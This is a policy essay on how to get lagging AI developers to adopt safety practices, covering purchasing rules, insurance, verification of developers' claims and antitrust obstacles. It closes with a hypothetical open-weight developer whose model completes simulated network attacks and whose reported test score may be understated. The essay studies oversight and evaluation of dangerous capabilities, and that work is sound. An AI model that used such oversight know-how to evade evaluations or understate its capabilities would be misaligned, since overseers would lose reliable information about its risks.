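Direct tests of a model may put more pressure on a developer than a letter grade does. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 came out before Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, though the report may not have influenced that decision.

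Large customers can refuse to buy from a developer that hasn't tested its models. This raises the value of a good reputation (*R* in the adoption condition), but mostly for dangers that affect the customer. A bank cares whether a chatbot invents an account balance, but has less reason to ask whether the chatbot could help a stranger make a pathogen. A government has to protect the public, so it could ask about that risk in its contracts. No published study appears to have measured whether a purchasing rule has led an AI developer to adopt a safety practice.

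Purchasing rules also have a gap when a developer publishes its model's weights, because users can download the model without signing a contract. Cloud companies that host open-weight models could partly close this gap by asking for test results before they offer a new model. That would reach customers who want a ready-made service, but not people who run their own copy.

Insurance can make a policyholder more careful or less so. A company that knows its insurer will pay has less reason to avoid accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. An insurer reduces harm only if its inspections, conditions and prices more than make up for this. Trout finds that current AI insurance covers only small and medium-sized accidents involving products, and that it is too early to say how it affects the care companies take.

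CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes many insurers as excluding AI risks from coverage when they could be setting standards for it. Generative AI fails three of the nine criteria in a common test of whether a risk is insurable, and has difficulty meeting five more. An exclusion may discourage a company from using AI, but it gives the developer no guidance on which tests to run.

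Trout would require a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer they own together, like NEIL. It could inspect its members and pay for safety research that benefits them all. Because developers would have to share the insurer, none could set up a lenient one of its own. The money might matter less than the inspections. Trout doubts that the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if each company had to keep $20 billion in reserve for an accident.

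The nuclear industry's history also suggests that insurance needs the right design to spread safety practices. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's operator had liability insurance from an ordinary insurer. A 1975 law also made all operators share the cost of very large accidents, but they would pay only after one happened. Operators founded INPO and NEIL only after Three Mile Island. AI developers may also wait for a disaster unless a government makes them act earlier.

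### Checking what developers report

Verification is narrower than evaluation. Bucknall and colleagues use the term for confirming or refuting a specific claim, such as that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset. An inspector checking only that claim doesn't need to learn everything else about the model. An inspection can still expose secrets, for example how a data center protects its hardware, and methods that avoid this are at an early stage.

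When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can repeat the developer's tests or try new questions that it couldn't have prepared for. These checks happen after release, so they can't prevent harm from that model, but they can show whether the developer's next report deserves trust. Testing a closed model this way requires access that only its developer or a government can arrange.

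To find out whether anyone acted on a test result, an inspector has to read records of the release decision and talk to the people who ran the test, because repeating the test won't show this. INPO discouraged box-ticking and had its inspectors watch how operators and trainers handled simulated emergencies. Inspectors at an AI developer could similarly give its staff an invented bad result shortly before a launch and see whether anyone delays it.

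### Antitrust law and other obstacles

Companies that cooperate on safety may face accusations of conspiring against their customers. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

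Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems enough for most kinds of help. Two companies can agree on how to run a virology test without keeping any product from customers. An agreement to delay their models does keep products from customers, so the legal risk is greatest for the joint delays that would do most to persuade an unwilling developer. A law requiring the delay would remove the need for a private agreement.

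Leaders may also hesitate to share safety techniques that could help a competitor. Bucknall and colleagues note that training a model on people's feedback, originally a safety technique, also made models more useful. But leaders benefit when a laggard tests its models and delays dangerous ones, because a careful rival then loses less by waiting and the laggard is less likely to cause an accident that hurts the whole industry. Leaders give up very little by sharing evaluation software.

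The leaders' own practices may also not be good enough to copy, since even the peer ceiling for safety frameworks was only 54%. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and that for loss of control they mostly described research they hoped to do. Several also judged their own risk relative to their competitors'. If a laggard did the same, it would be easier for all companies to lower their standards together.

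Laggards should copy individual practices that have worked and leave out clauses that weaken them. They can also adapt these practices to their own circumstances, as the first hospitals to adopt quality management did. For example, an open-weight developer could model its biology tests on OpenAI's but would need a stricter rule for releases. Waiting for the leaders to perfect their practices would be a mistake, since even a flawed hacking test can reveal a danger that would be missed without any test.

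### A worked example

Larch, a hypothetical AI developer, has 400 employees and publishes the weights of all its models. Eight employees work on safety, all of them on refusals and jailbreaks. Larch has no safety framework, doesn't test its models' hacking or biology capabilities, and hasn't said who decides on releases. Its chief executive often says that people exaggerate the dangers of AI.

A nonprofit testing group starts with a request that takes no expertise to meet, and Larch agrees to name its chief technology officer as the person who decides on releases. The group then offers to test the hacking ability of Larch's next model for free, in confidence and without delaying the launch. Larch accepts, which suggests that its chief executive's remarks were a poor guide to what the company would do.

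The model completes six of ten simulated network attacks, compared with two for its predecessor. When Larch's safety staff try to repeat the tests, the model completes only three attacks because the staff don't know how to give it the right tools. The testers recommend holding back the weights for 30 days so that makers of widely used software can fix the flaws the model finds. Larch refuses because a competitor plans to release a similar model in three weeks.

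Larch therefore cannot test its models properly and is unwilling to delay their release. If a regulator had first fined it for having no hacking tests, the eight employees would probably have run their own version and reported the reassuring score of three.

The group lends Larch two evaluators for six months to help with the testing. They work with its staff on the next model and help it hire a permanent head of evaluations, who reports to the chief technology officer. The help has worked if Larch's own staff get about the same results as outsiders on tasks they haven't seen before.

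More training won't persuade Larch to accept the delay, because it expects the delay to cost $4 million in lost sales. But $10 million of Larch's yearly revenue comes from one cloud company, which decides on its own to host powerful open-weight models only if software makers have had access to them for 30 days first. Larch would now lose more by refusing than by waiting. If no large customer were willing to set such a condition, a regulator would have to.

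Larch then adopts a written rule that the chief technology officer must hold back a model's weights for 30 days if the model completes at least half of the simulated attacks. Larch reports that its next model completed four of ten and publishes the weights immediately. An outside laboratory downloads them and runs ten new simulations of similar difficulty, and the model completes eight. The laboratory asks for the original test records, including any runs Larch left out of its report, to learn whether the staff made a mistake or a manager chose the score.
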